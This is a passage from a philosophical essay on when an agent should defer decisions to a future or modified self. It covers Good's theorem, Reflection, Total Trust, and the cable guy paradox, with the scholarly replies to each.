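If an agent expects a long series of modifications, free information may always be on its way. If the agent can always put off its choice and does so every time, it will never act. Skyrms points out that the theorem doesn't justify this, since it compares choosing now with choosing later, not with never choosing.

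### Learning as willingness to wait

In Good's proof, the successor learns some proposition for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light that makes a claim more probable without settling it. Skyrms makes no assumption about what causes the change in belief, which could be an observation or an hour of thought. He requires only that the agent satisfy Reflection, which he calls condition M.

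His argument uses the value of the best available option at each credence. In the well example, this is 10p or 5, whichever is larger, where p is the credence in water. Its graph is flat until p reaches 0.5, then rises. The graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below the graph. So if the successor's credences average out to the present one, the average value of the successor's best option is at least the value of the best option today.

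That average consists of the successor's own estimates, so the present agent needs a reason to believe them. Reflection excludes cases like the malfunction from the first section, which produces the same credences as the geologist's report, with the same probabilities, but has nothing to do with water. The successor's estimates of its best option still average 6.6, but the present agent values A at 6 and B at 5 whatever the malfunction does. Since this successor would choose A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, leaving the choice to it is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4, while choosing A today is worth 6.

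Economists use the same convex curve. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) represents information as a distribution of possible later beliefs whose average is the present belief. In that model, giving the agent another separate decision never makes the information less valuable. An agent with several choices pending would therefore have more reason to wait, if its successor will respond to the information in a Bayesian way.

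The argument also runs in the other direction. In *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, Huttegger (2014) derives reflection from the postulate that genuine learning can't foreseeably lead an agent to make worse decisions than it could have made beforehand. On this view, a change counts as learning only if the agent would be willing to postpone every decision until after it.

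To see why, suppose Reflection fails because the agent's present credence in X, conditional on its later credence being 0.9, is only 0.7. Consider a ticket that costs 0.8 and pays 1 if X is true, with the sale void unless the later credence is 0.9. The successor would buy the ticket in that case, but the present agent expects that purchase to lose 0.1, so it would rather refuse the ticket today. A similar ticket exists for any gap between the two credences, so they must be equal if the agent would leave all such decisions to its successor.

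The Sirens' song therefore isn't a learning experience for Ulysses, who won't let his later self steer after hearing it. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that we can represent a shift from one set of credences to several possible later ones as conditionalization if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them. So a change that satisfies Reflection has the structure of learning from evidence, even if nobody can state what the evidence was.

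This is less demanding than Qualified Reflection in one way, since the agent doesn't need a theory of how its successor will form beliefs. But the agent's willingness to wait depends on its present opinion of the change, so a gullible agent would postpone its decisions until after a harmful modification that it mistook for learning. The postulate connects the agent's trust in its successor with the choices it should leave to that successor, but it can't show that the trust is well placed.

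### An overconfident successor

Suppose the agent's credence in X is 0.5, and tomorrow its successor will report either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. The agent thinks that whichever figure the successor reports will be right. The successor can then bet 1 unit at even money, for or against X. If the agent placed this bet today, it would expect to gain nothing. The successor will take the side it favours and win with probability 0.8, so the expected gain from leaving the bet to the successor is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 units.

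Suppose a modification makes the successor overconfident. Its evidence still supports only 0.8 or 0.2, but it reports 0.99 or 0.01. Reflection fails, because the agent's credence in X given a report of 0.99 is 0.8. The even-money bet is still worth leaving to the successor, which will take the same side as before and win just as often.

A bet that risks 19 units to win 1 is different. The successor expects to gain 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.80 and accepts. The present agent expects to lose 3 units, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 19 = −3. It would refuse this bet today, so it shouldn't leave the decision to the successor.

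| Units risked to win 1 | Best choice today | Left to a successor that reports 0.8 or 0.2 | Left to one that reports 0.99 or 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 (refuses) | −3 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 (refuses) | 0 (refuses) |

The successor's overconfidence does harm only when it changes the choice. If the bet risks less than 4 units, it is worth taking at a credence of either 0.8 or 0.99. If it risks more than 99 units, even the overconfident successor declines. Between 4 and 99 units, the successor accepts bets it should refuse. Whether the agent should defer to this successor therefore depends on the stakes.

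The agent can also let the successor choose within limits. If it can arrange today that the successor may not risk more than 4 units to win 1, it keeps all the benefit of the successor's better information in these bets and avoids the losses. But to set the limit correctly, it has to know roughly how overconfident the successor will be.

### Total Trust

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, turn the preference for another's choices into a general account of deference. An agent defers to an expert, they propose, if for any decision it would rather give the expert power of attorney than decide for itself. The expert may be another person or a better-informed future self. They prove that an agent has this preference exactly when it satisfies a condition they call *Total Trust*. Applied to a successor, it is:

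E_now(Q | E_later(Q) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity Q and every threshold t

E stands for an estimate, meaning an expected value. The condition requires the present agent's estimate of a quantity to be at least t, given that the successor's estimate is at least t. It follows that the same holds for "at most". A credence in a claim is an estimate of a quantity that equals 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the condition covers credences too. The overconfident successor fails the condition at t = 0.99, because the agent's estimate is only 0.8 given that the successor's is at least 0.99.

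One half of the proof is short. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that the agent's estimate of Q, given that the successor's estimate is at least 10, is only 7. Suppose also that the choice is between Q and a fixed sum just under 10, close enough to 10 that the successor will take Q if its estimate is at least 10 and the sum otherwise. The agent would prefer the sum in the cases where the successor takes Q, so it would do better to take the sum today than to let the successor choose.

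The condition has to cover all quantities because trust in a successor's credences isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example in which the agent assigns credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possible states of the world. The agent passes the corresponding test for every credence the expert might have, including conditional credences. But one option pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert will expect a gain and accept this option whatever its opinions turn out to be, while the agent expects to lose 0.26.

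Total Trust can hold where Reflection fails, for instance when the expert is *modest*, meaning that it isn't certain its own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. A successor may be modest because it doesn't know its own credences perfectly. Adapting an example from the paper, suppose the successor's credence in water will be 0.9 if there is water and 0.2 if there is none, while the present agent's is 0.5. The successor will be closer to the truth in either case, so the agent would let it decide. Yet if the agent learned that the successor's credence was 0.9, it should be certain of water, not just 0.9 confident, because only water produces that credence. The successor can't make this inference, since it isn't sure that its credence is 0.9. The agent also expects the successor's credence to average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which differs from its own 0.5. An agent may therefore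 have good reason to leave its decisions to a successor whose expected credence differs from its own.

New Reflection, an earlier attempt to handle modest experts, requires an agent to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues argue that this is too weak. Suppose the successor's credence that there is water will be 0.2 if there is water and 0.8 if there isn't. An agent with credence 0.5 satisfies New Reflection, but it would be certain to lose an even-money bet on water if it let this successor choose which side to take.

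### Trust on a single question

If the successor is certain to know its own credences, Total Trust about everything is equivalent to Reflection. But an agent may want to defer on only one question, and then the two are again not equivalent. *Deference Done Better* proves this, and *Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, illustrates it with a weather forecaster, Alice, who always reports a 100, 75, 25 or 0 per cent chance of rain. When she reports 75 per cent, your own credence should be 0.70, so you don't satisfy Reflection. When you learn only that she reported at least 75 per cent, your credence should be 0.75. You would still do at least as well by letting her decide any bet about rain as by deciding it yourself, so long as you hand it over before you hear her forecast.

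Alice's overconfidence does no harm because the gains from her stronger forecast make up for the losses from her weaker one. For example, suppose a ticket costs 0.74 and pays 1 if it rains. Alice buys it when she reports a 75 per cent chance of rain, and you expect that purchase to lose 0.04. She also buys it when she reports 100 per cent, and you expect that purchase to gain 0.26. The figures imply that she reports 75 per cent five times as often as 100 per cent, so her purchases gain 0.01 on average. The successor that reports 0.99 has no stronger forecast whose gains could make up for its bad bets.

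Underconfidence is less dangerous. In the discussion of *Local Trust*, your credence in rain is 0.5 and Alice will report either 0.6 or 0.4, but you would be certain of rain if she reported 0.6 and certain of no rain if she reported 0.4. She is far too cautious and will turn down some bets that are sure to win. You would have turned those down too, so you lose nothing by letting her decide on plain bets about rain.

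You could still lose on a bet that also depends on Alice's credence. Suppose a bet against rain risks 0.3 to win 0.7 and is void unless she reports 0.6. Her credence gives it an expected value of 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.10, so she accepts, but you know it can only lose. So if an expert knows her own mind, trusting her on every question requires Reflection, while trusting her only about the weather doesn't. An agent should therefore be more careful about leaving its successor a choice whose payoff depends on the successor's own state of mind.

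Dorst and colleagues also connect trust with accuracy. They prove that an agent totally trusts an expert's estimate of a quantity exactly when it expects that estimate to be more accurate than its own on every reasonable measure. (A measure is reasonable if every agent expects its own estimate to score better than any other particular number.) The overconfident successor shows why a single measure isn't enough. Measured by squared distance from the truth, the present agent expects an inaccuracy of 0.25 from its own credence of 0.5 and only about 0.196 from the successor's. On a logarithmic measure, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it expects about 0.69 from itself and 0.93 from the successor. So the successor's better expected score on the first measure doesn't mean the agent can leave every bet to it.

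*Deference Done Better* proves this result for one quantity at a time. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends it to measures that score all of an expert's estimates together. In 2021, Dorst and colleagues also conjectured that trusting an expert on a particular question is equivalent to preferring the expert's choice in every decision that depends only on that question, but they proved only that the preference implies the trust.

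### If the successor has other utilities

Good's proof uses the same utilities before and after the information arrives, and *Deference Done Better* also uses the payoffs of the agent that defers. Total Trust is therefore a reason for the present agent to pursue its current aims using the successor's credences, but a real successor will pursue its own aims.

Suppose the crew stays and the successor reads the report correctly, but also comes to care about the neighbour and so values the southern well at 8. It will choose A after a favourable report (9 against 8) and B after an unfavourable one (4 against 8). An unmodified successor would have made the same choices, so waiting is still worth 6.6 to the present agent. If the successor instead valued the southern well at 9.5, it would choose B whatever the report said. Waiting would then give the present agent an expected utility of 5, less than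 the 6 it could have by choosing A today. Both successors have the same credences, which the present agent trusts completely.

The present agent has to test the successor by using its own utilities to score the choices the successor would actually make. It has to repeat the test for each decision or type of decision, because no successor with relevantly different utilities can pass every time. The two will disagree about some choices even when they agree on all the facts. Alternatively, the agent could defer only to the successor's beliefs. It could instruct the crew today to drill in the north if the successor's credence in water is above 0.5, and otherwise in the south. This works only if the successor reports its credence honestly, and a successor that wants the southern well has a motive to lie.

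An agent might also think that its present utilities are mistaken and that its successor will have better ones. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, an agent that is uncertain what is valuable may have reason to refine its values. The paper's model satisfies Steele and Stefánsson's (2021) principle that a rational agent shouldn't expect its ranking of the options to change. By that standard, an agent isn't anticipating a refinement of its values if it can already predict that concern for the neighbour will make it prefer the southern well.

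## The cable guy case: regret that is certain but has no set time

A successor that conditionalizes on true evidence and keeps the agent's utilities has passed every test so far. In 2005 the philosopher Alan Hájek described a case in which neither of an agent's two options looks better today, yet the agent is certain that such a successor will regret one of them.

### The bet

A technician from the cable company, the "cable guy", will come to the agent's home tomorrow after 8 am and before 4 pm. The agent knows nothing more about when, so it spreads its credence evenly over the eight hours. A friend proposes a bet in which the agent picks the morning (up to and including noon) or the afternoon, wins $10 if the cable guy comes in that half of the day, and loses $10 if he doesn't. The agent cares only about the money. It has credence 0.5 in each half, so both bets have an expected utility of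 0.

Suppose the agent bets on the morning and nobody has come by 9 am. Three morning hours and four afternoon hours remain, so its credence in a morning arrival is 3/7. It now expects to lose $1.43 and would expect to gain $1.43 from the opposite bet, so its regret is $2.86.

| Time | Chance that he hasn't come yet | Credence in a morning arrival if he hasn't | Regret at having bet on the morning |
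|---|---|---|---|
| 8:01 am | 479/480 | 0.499 | $0.04 |
| 9 am | 7/8 | 0.429 | $2.86 |
| 10 am | 3/4 | 0.333 | $6.67 |
| 11 am | 5/8 | 0.200 | $12.00 |
| Just after noon | 1/2 | 0 | $20.00 |

The cable guy can't come at exactly 8, so some of the morning must pass before he arrives. During that time, an agent that bet on the morning will wish it had bet on the afternoon, though perhaps for only a fraction of a second. If the agent bets on the afternoon instead, its bet looks better the longer nobody comes, and it will have regrets only if he arrives in the morning, which has a probability of one half.

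That asymmetry looks like a reason to bet on the afternoon. Hájek turned this reason into a rule, *Avoid Certain Frustration* (ACF), which forbids choosing an option if you are certain that a rational future self will prefer the other, unless this is true of both options. *To Thine Own Self Be Untrue* (Rowbottom and Baumann, 2008) compares ACF with the rule of maximizing expected utility. Both rules seem plausible at first, but maximizing expected utility permits either bet, while ACF forbids the morning one.

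### No first moment of regret

The certainty of the regret depends on time being continuous. Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008) show this in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* by asking when the regret begins. If it had a first moment, that moment would have to be after 8, because the agent has nothing to regret until some of the morning has gone. But then the cable guy might come between 8 and that moment, and the agent would win without ever having a regret. So for the regret to be certain, the agent must have it at every moment after 8 up to some later time, with no first moment, just as there is no smallest number above zero.

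Suppose the day is divided into 480 one-minute slots and the agent updates only at the end of each slot. It has no regret if the cable guy comes in the first slot, because by the time it updates it knows that it has won. The chance of regret is therefore 479/480, or about 99.8 per cent. With one-second slots, it is 28,799/28,800. ACF applies only when the chance is 1, which no finite number of slots reaches.

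An agent that updates in a finite number of steps can still be certain of regret in other situations, but then ACF gives it no bad advice. At the first step where the agent regrets its choice, whichever step that is, the other option will have the higher expected utility. Today's expected utilities are an average of those later ones, so the other option is already better today, and ACF recommends the same option as expected utility.

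No person could have a regret at every instant after 8. Kierland and colleagues accept this, but they take ACF to be a principle for all possible rational agents, so the limits of actual agents are no defence of it. Rowbottom and Baumann add that it is misleading to talk of wishing, since the cable guy might arrive a picosecond after 8. It is enough that the afternoon bet would have the higher expected utility for the agent at that point. A more radical response is to deny that the situation is possible. In *Avoiding regrets*, Pruss (2023) thinks he can probably rule it out with causal finitism, the view that nothing can depend on infinitely many causes.

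### Hájek's verdict

Hájek rejected ACF and kept expected utility. His explanation, as Rowbottom and Baumann report it, is that the agent can't properly specify the future self. It knows that some later self will prefer the afternoon, but not whether this will be the self at 8:00:01 or at 9:15.

On his account, Reflection survives because it concerns the agent's credence at a particular time. For example, the probability that the cable guy will have come by 9 am is 1/8, in which case the agent will be certain of a morning arrival. The probability that he won't have come is 7/8, in which case its credence in a morning arrival will be 3/7. Its expected credence at 9 am is therefore 1/8 × 1 + 7/8 × 3/7 = 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2. Kierland and colleagues do this calculation for every time of day and always get one half. So the agent doesn't expect its credence in a morning arrival to be lower at any particular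 time than it is now, although it is certain that this credence will be lower at some time.

Hájek admitted that this leaves something of a paradox. It is rational for the agent to bet on the morning even though it knows that a better-informed but otherwise similar future self will regret the bet.

Rowbottom and Baumann find the diagnosis "incomplete at best". To be certain of regret at 8:30, the agent would have to be certain that the cable guy won't come before 8:30. That information would favour the afternoon just as much if it came from a trusted friend and the agent never considered its future selves. On their view, a named time matters only because of the information that comes with it.

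*Cable Guy and van Fraassen's Reflection Principle* (Pruss 2023) gives a later variant in which the regret has a set time, without that information. The agent is abroad all day while a camera records its front door. In the evening, an associate plays it the tape, starting during the last second before 6 pm and choosing the moment so that the cable guy has not yet appeared on the screen at exactly 6 pm. The agent can't see a clock. It therefore knows in advance that at exactly 6 pm it will think the afternoon more likely than the morning, even though it will still have learned nothing about when he came.

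Pruss is arguing against Reflection itself. The agent can't say what its credence at 6 pm will be, only that it will be above one half, so he uses a stronger principle: if you are sure of having a credence of at least r at a given time, you should have at least r now. He also needs infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. If the tape has been running for more than an infinitesimal time, the credence at 6 pm exceeds one half by more than any infinitesimal. The stronger principle then requires the agent to raise its credence today, which is absurd. Anyone who does without infinitesimals can avoid this refutation, but the tape is still a problem for the idea that naming a clock time separates good foresight from bad.

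A commenter on the post replied that the agent at 6 pm doesn't know that it is 6 pm. If somebody told it, the empty doorway on the screen would be no evidence, because the associate had timed the tape to show one. Pruss thought it too much to require that the later self know the exact time. The commenter seems to have the better of this, because the associate picks the moment by looking at when the cable guy arrives. One can do the same in the original case by speaking of "the moment halfway between 8 am and his arrival". An agent that has bet on the morning is certain of regret at that moment, but it can't recognise the moment when it comes. (Probability theorists call a moment that can be recognised in this way a stopping time.)

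### The clock run backwards

Rowbottom and Baumann's own case against ACF changes how the agent learns when the cable guy arrived. The agent goes away for the day and leaves its keys with a neighbour. At 7:30 the next morning, the neighbour hands it an alarm clock that will sound exactly 24 hours after the cable guy's arrival. While the clock is silent, the agent is in a similar position to one waiting at the door, and if it has bet on the morning, it is again certain of regret.

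Then they reverse the clock. It starts at 4 pm, runs back towards 8 am, and sounds when it shows the time he came. This rules out the afternoon hours first, so the agent is now certain to regret the afternoon bet. ACF therefore recommends the afternoon if the clock will run forwards and the morning if it will run backwards. But the cable guy has come and gone before either clock starts, and the clock's direction is no evidence of when he came.

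They add a version in which a friend makes the bet against you, and you then decide which way the clock will run. You can make sure he is frustrated whichever side he took, but this won't improve your chance of winning.

Even if ACF is meant only to spare people frustration and not to help them win, that doesn't justify following it here, because the case excludes the pain of regret and counts only money. If regret is only a difference in expected utility, avoiding it is worthwhile only if the regret indicates which bet will win, and the two clocks show that it doesn't.

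Greg Restall (2006), in *On the Cable Guy Paradox*, agrees that ACF should be rejected but denies that the cable guy case refutes it, because he doesn't think the regret is certain. The friend might cancel the bet, or both might go out for the day. The friend might even shut the agent in a cupboard and, after 4 pm, show it a film of the front door in reverse. Restall reports that his argument has convinced nobody but himself. Hájek can stipulate that the agent is certain it will be watching. But Restall's doubts apply to any real agent, and an agent that is never quite certain of its future regrets can never apply ACF.

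### Changes of mind that are in vain

Rowbottom and Baumann explain the result by asking how often the change of mind would be a mistake. An agent that bets on the morning is certain to change its mind. The change is "in vain" if the cable guy then comes in the morning, because the original bet wins, but not if he comes in the afternoon. Morning and afternoon each have a probability of one half, so knowing that it will change its mind gives the agent no evidence about which bet will win.

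In the well case, by contrast, the agent's credence in water at the northern plot falls from 0.6 to 0.4, given that it will regret choosing that plot because of an unfavourable report. Rowbottom and Baumann give a similar contrast. If the agent expected to learn that heavy traffic would hold the cable guy up all morning, it should switch to the afternoon today. Over many such days, the agent would win more bets by agreeing with its future self, whereas always picking the afternoon in the original case wins only half.

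They also doubt that the later self's extra information counts for much, citing Keynes's remark that an argument based on more evidence isn't thereby more likely to be right. This goes too far, because by Good's theorem the agent should expect to gain from free information if it can still act on it. Suppose the friend lets the agent change sides once, at 9 am, if the cable guy hasn't come. If the agent first bets on the morning and switches at 9, it wins if he comes in the first hour or in the afternoon. Its chance of winning is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, so it expects to gain $2.50. If it switches at 8:01 instead, it expects to gain about 4 cents. If it switches before 8, it has only bet on the afternoon and expects to gain nothing.

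This partly resolves the puzzle Hájek left. The self at 9 am is right to prefer the afternoon, and the agent would do well to let it choose. But the agent profits from switching only because the morning bet has already had an hour in which it could have won. An agent that adopts the later preference in advance gives up the chance of winning in that hour and gets nothing in return.

### Regret that is almost certain

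Kierland and colleagues have another argument, in which the cable guy can come at any time from one minute before 8 and the morning bet covers the extra minute. The morning now has 241 of the 481 minutes, so it is the better bet by about 4 cents. But the agent will regret it unless he comes in that first minute, so the chance of regret is 480/481. If the extra time is a single second, regret is even more likely, and the morning is still the better bet. So a rule against *nearly* certain regret would be false, however strictly one defined "nearly".

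ACF could still be true, but only if something special happened when the probability reached exactly 1. Kierland and colleagues concede that certainty sometimes seems to matter. A lottery ticket that is almost certain to lose may be worth buying, unlike one that is certain to lose. But in that case the change comes at some probability just below 1, depending on the prize and the number of tickets, rather than at 1 itself, as ACF would need.

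The argument makes ACF look suspicious without refuting it, since a determined defender could accept the jump. It also shows how little the agent could ever give up by following ACF in this case. As the extra time shrinks, regret gets closer to certain and the advantage of the morning bet shrinks too. When regret is certain, the advantage is zero. The agent already knew that the morning bet was then no better than the afternoon one, and the certainty of regret doesn't make it worse.

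Suppose the friend charges one cent for betting on the afternoon. The morning bet now has the higher expected utility, and ACF permits it, because the cable guy might come in the first 14 seconds, before the delay has made the afternoon a cent more attractive. ACF can rule out one of two exactly tied bets here, but it can't require the agent to pay even a cent to avoid regret.

For the same reason, a bookmaker can't make a sure profit (a Dutch book) from the agent's foreseen change of mind, as a commenter on Pruss's *Avoiding regrets* points out. In the fever case, one could. The bookmaker might plan to cancel the agent's morning bet for a small fee once the agent regrets it. But the agent won't pay until its expected loss exceeds the fee, and the cable guy may come before then.

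Sesardić (2018), in *Avoid Certain Frustration*, tries to weaken ACF's appeal by dividing the day differently, into two sets of times called white and grey. The agent bets on one of them. White consists of the first trillionth of a second after 8 am and all of the afternoon except its first trillionth of a second. Grey is the rest of the day. Each set totals four hours, so the two bets again have the same expected utility.

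An agent that bets on white is certain to regret it, because some white time will pass before anyone arrives. ACF therefore recommends grey. But once two trillionths of a second have passed without an arrival, more grey time than white has passed, and an agent that bet on grey will regret its bet too. Even if the short intervals were a full second each, its chance of avoiding this regret would be only 1 in 14,400. Sesardić argues that ACF is plausible because the later self is better informed, and the self that regrets grey is later and better informed than the one that was certain to regret white.

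Hájek replied, in correspondence that Sesardić quotes, that the new case only strengthens the paradoxical reasoning. Choosing grey brings certain gladness and only probable frustration, and choosing white does the reverse, so there are now two reasons to prefer grey. (He didn't endorse this reasoning, but was surprised that one has to reject it.) Sesardić answers that these would be good reasons only if the amounts were equal. With one-second intervals and $10 stakes, the certain regret about white stays below a tenth of a cent until the grey period begins, while the nearly certain regret about grey can grow to almost $20.

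That comparison counts only the regret that builds up during the wait. An agent that bets on white and sees the cable guy arrive at 10 am loses and regrets the full $20. The chance of such an arrival is about one half, so white is no safer than grey in the end. This undercuts Sesardić's claim that white's smaller potential frustration is a reason to choose it, but his main conclusion, that choosing white isn't obviously irrational, doesn't depend on that claim.

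*A solution to the Cable Guy paradox* (2009), a reply in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, also starts from the judgement that the two original bets are equally attractive and tries to rebut the argument for the later one. The commenter on Pruss's post, after a quick search of the literature, found that everyone who had written about ACF, including Hájek, had rejected or modified it. Philosophers still disagree about where ACF goes wrong.

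### A successor that will regret A at some unknown moment

The well can have the same structure as the bet. Suppose the agent is certain that there is water somewhere in the first 80 metres under a plot, with every depth equally likely. It has to order a pump that works only in the upper 40 metres (A) or one that works only in the lower 40 (B). The right pump has utility 10 and the wrong one 0, so each order has an expected utility of 5. As the drill goes down through dry ground, the successor is certain to wish for B at some point, even if only during the first few millimetres.

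This is a reason to put off the order if the agent can, but not a reason to order B, since the successor would be certain to regret B if a survey worked up from the bottom instead. Once the drill has gone down 10 metres, the successor will pick the right pump with probability 5/8, which is worth 6.25. The agent should be willing to give up as much as 1.25 for the delay.

The pump case, like Hájek's, assumes a successor that reads its evidence correctly and wants what the agent wants. The agent has even less reason to defer to regret caused by a fever. The agent should also check that it will wish it had chosen the same alternative however things turn out. Restall reports Lloyd Humberstone's example of a bet on a horse in the Melbourne Cup. If the horse loses, the bettor will wish they hadn't bet, and if it wins, they will wish they had bet more. They are certain to regret the amount they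 staked, but they can't use that to decide whether to stake more or less. Restall isn't sure this is a counterexample to ACF. It probably isn't, since there is no single alternative the bettor is certain to prefer.

Some regrets should still count even when the agent doesn't know when they will come. The agent waiting for the cable guy knows neither when its regret will come nor how large it will be, and Kierland and colleagues argue that not knowing the size is what matters. They think an agent that knew the size would have a reason to avoid the morning bet even without knowing the time.

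## Whether the time or the amount of foreseen regret matters

In the cable guy case, an agent that bets on the morning is certain to regret it at some point, although the afternoon bet is no better. The agent doesn't know when the regret will come or how large it will be. Hájek traced the problem to not knowing the time, while Kierland and colleagues trace it to not knowing the amount. Agents often know one without the other. An agent may know the day a report is due but not how bad it will be, or know what it will end up thinking but not when.

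### Regret as negative gladness

Kierland and colleagues put regret on the same scale as its opposite, gladness. The agent's gladness is how much more the chosen option turns out to be worth than the rejected one. If the chosen option turns out to be worth 10 less, the agent's gladness is −10, which is the same as a regret of 10. Until the agent knows the outcome, it compares the two options' expected utilities.

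Their example is an even bet that at least ten of twenty coin tosses will land heads. If the first toss landed tails, the agent would have no regret, rather than the small regret they suppose, because exactly half of the possible results of the other nineteen tosses contain at least ten heads. After a second tail, the chance of winning is about 0.41 and the regret at $10 stakes is $3.71. A third tail raises the regret to $7.42.

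*Expected Future Gladness* is the average of the amounts of gladness the agent may have at a later time, weighted by its present credence in each. Kierland and colleagues propose that an agent with two options should not choose one if the agent's expected future gladness about it is negative at an "end-of-the-day" time, when the agent has all the relevant information it will ever get. They prefer this time because the successor is the best guide then, though they add that other times would give the same advice.

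In the well example, once the crew has drilled in the north, the agent will be glad by 5 if there is water (10 against 5) and sorry by 5 if there is none (0 against 5). Its expected gladness about A is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. This equals A's advantage in expected utility today, and the agent gets the same figure if it looks only as far ahead as the geologist's report.

The figures agree because both calculations average the same thing. Once the outcome is settled, gladness is the difference in utility between the two options, so its average today is the difference between their expected utilities. Before then, the successor's gladness is the average of that difference over the outcomes still open, and averaging those averages gives the same result.

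Kierland and colleagues accept that gladness therefore adds nothing to expected utility as a guide to choice. But it shows what Avoid Certain Frustration (ACF) ignores, namely how large the regret is and how much gladness there might be instead. By 4 pm, an agent that bet on the morning is as likely to be glad by $20 as to be sorry by $20. At earlier times, a likely small regret balances an unlikely large gladness:

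- 9 am: 1/8 × $20 − 7/8 × $2.86 = 0
- 10 am: 1/4 × $20 − 3/4 × $6.67 = 0

The agent's expected credence in a morning arrival likewise stays at one half, as Reflection requires. At 10 am it is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as at 9 am.

### Two messages from God

So far this agrees with Hájek, since the agent is not certain of regret at any particular time. But Kierland and colleagues doubt that the time is what matters, and imagine two messages from God, whom the agent trusts completely.

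In one message, God tells the agent that it would regret a certain choice by a stated amount, but not when. Kierland and colleagues think this should influence the choice, and the cable guy case supports them. Suppose God says that the agent will at some time regret a morning bet by $4. The regret reaches $4 at 9:20 if the cable guy hasn't come, so the message implies that he won't come before then. The agent's credence in a morning arrival should drop to 0.4, which makes the afternoon bet $4 better today.

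In the other message, God names the time of the regret but not the amount, and the agent has no other information about the amount. Kierland and colleagues think this message gives the agent no guidance, because of what they call swamping. Suppose the agent decides, because of the message, that it would pay $1 to avoid the option. If the regret turns out to be one cent, the agent has overshot the right price by 99 times that price. If the regret is a hundredth of a cent, it has overshot by 9,999 times. Whatever price the agent picks, the overshoot has no upper limit by this measure, because the regret could be arbitrarily small. They conclude that the message shouldn't put the agent off the option at all.

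### What a known time settles

This conclusion is too strong. Suppose an official who has read the geologist's report tells the agent that it will regret choosing the northern plot when it reads the report tomorrow, but won't say how much. The agent thinks the regret might be 0.1, 2 or 4, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its expected regret is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.45. Since expected regret equals the difference in expected utility today, the southern plot is already better by 1.45.

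Other credences would give a different average, but it would always be above zero, because the average of positive amounts is positive. This holds even if there is no smallest possible regret. If the regret might be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end, with those same numbers as the probabilities, its average is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. In general, an agent that is certain its regret will be above zero must give some credence to its being above a tenth, a hundredth or some smaller positive threshold. That makes the average positive, since the agent gives no credence to being glad instead.

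So if the agent knows when it will feel the regret, it knows which option to choose, and the only open question is how much it should pay to avoid the other one. Kierland and colleagues are right about that price, but an agent that only has to pick a plot doesn't need to know it.

The swamping argument goes wrong by measuring the error as a multiple of the right price. An agent that maximizes expected utility cares about the error's size in utility, which can't exceed the $1 it offered, and weighs that against the chance that the regret will be much larger than $1. The argument also applies equally to the official's message and the ordinary cable guy case, since the regret might be tiny in both. The two cases differ because an agent waiting for the cable guy may be very glad of its morning bet, whereas the official has ruled out gladness.

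### A known amount at an unknown time

Kierland and colleagues are on firmer ground with their other claim, that the agent can do without the time if it knows the amount. They apply the same idea to credences in a principle they call *Quantified Reflection*:

P_now(X | at some future time t, P_t(X) = x) = x

Ordinary Reflection has a particular time in place of "some future time". To motivate the change, they suppose that God tells the agent it will have credence 0.6 in a claim on a particular day. By Reflection, it should have credence 0.6 now. If God says only that this will happen on one of two days, or on one of three, it would be strange for the agent to be free to ignore the message. They see no number of days at which that would change. (They assume an ideal agent, which updates by conditionalization and never forgets.)

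Rowbottom and Baumann discuss a similar case. You expect to keep tossing a coin of unknown bias, and you learn that after some unspecified number of tosses you will rationally put the probability of heads at 0.6. They find it plausible, though they aren't convinced, that you should move to 0.6 now. They suggest that this case may differ from the cable guy case because no finite number of tosses would settle the coin's bias, whereas the cable guy's arrival settles the bet. But the message about a $4 regret should move the agent to 0.4 even though the cable guy's arrival will settle that bet too. A better explanation is that in the coin case you know which credence you will reach, while the agent in the original cable guy case doesn't.

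We can calculate how likely the agent is to reach any particular credence. Suppose that w hours have passed since 8 am and nobody has come. The agent's credence in a morning arrival is then (4 − w)/(8 − w), and the chance of having to wait that long is (8 − w)/8. The credence falls to a given level a when (4 − w)/(8 − w) = a, which gives 8 − w = 4/(1 − a). Dividing by 8, the chance that the credence ever falls to a is

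0.5 / (1 − a)

| Credence in a morning arrival falls to | When, if he hasn't come | Chance that it ever falls this far | Regret at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 8:09 am | 98.0% | $0.40 |
| 0.45 | 8:44 am | 90.9% | $2.00 |
| 0.40 | 9:20 am | 83.3% | $4.00 |
| 0.25 | 10:40 am | 66.7% | $10.00 |
| 0 | noon | 50.0% | $20.00 |

The chance that the agent's credence will fall to a approaches 1 as a approaches 0.5, but it reaches 1 only at 0.5, the agent's current credence. The credence is therefore certain to fall below 0.5 without being certain to reach any particular lower figure. If the agent lowered its credence to 0.49 today in anticipation, there would be a 2 per cent chance that its credence would never have fallen that far had it waited. Kierland and colleagues point out that the same problem arises with any figure below 0.5, however close.

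Quantified Reflection gives the right answer for every row. For instance, the agent's credence in a morning arrival falls to 0.4 only if the cable guy has not come by 9:20, and given that he has not, the probability of a morning arrival is 0.4.

### Moments the successor can recognise

We can get the same formula more quickly by following the agent's credence until it either falls to a or jumps to 1 because the cable guy has come. If p is the chance that it falls to a, its expected value at that moment is p × a + (1 − p) × 1. Setting this equal to today's 0.5 gives p = 0.5/(1 − a).

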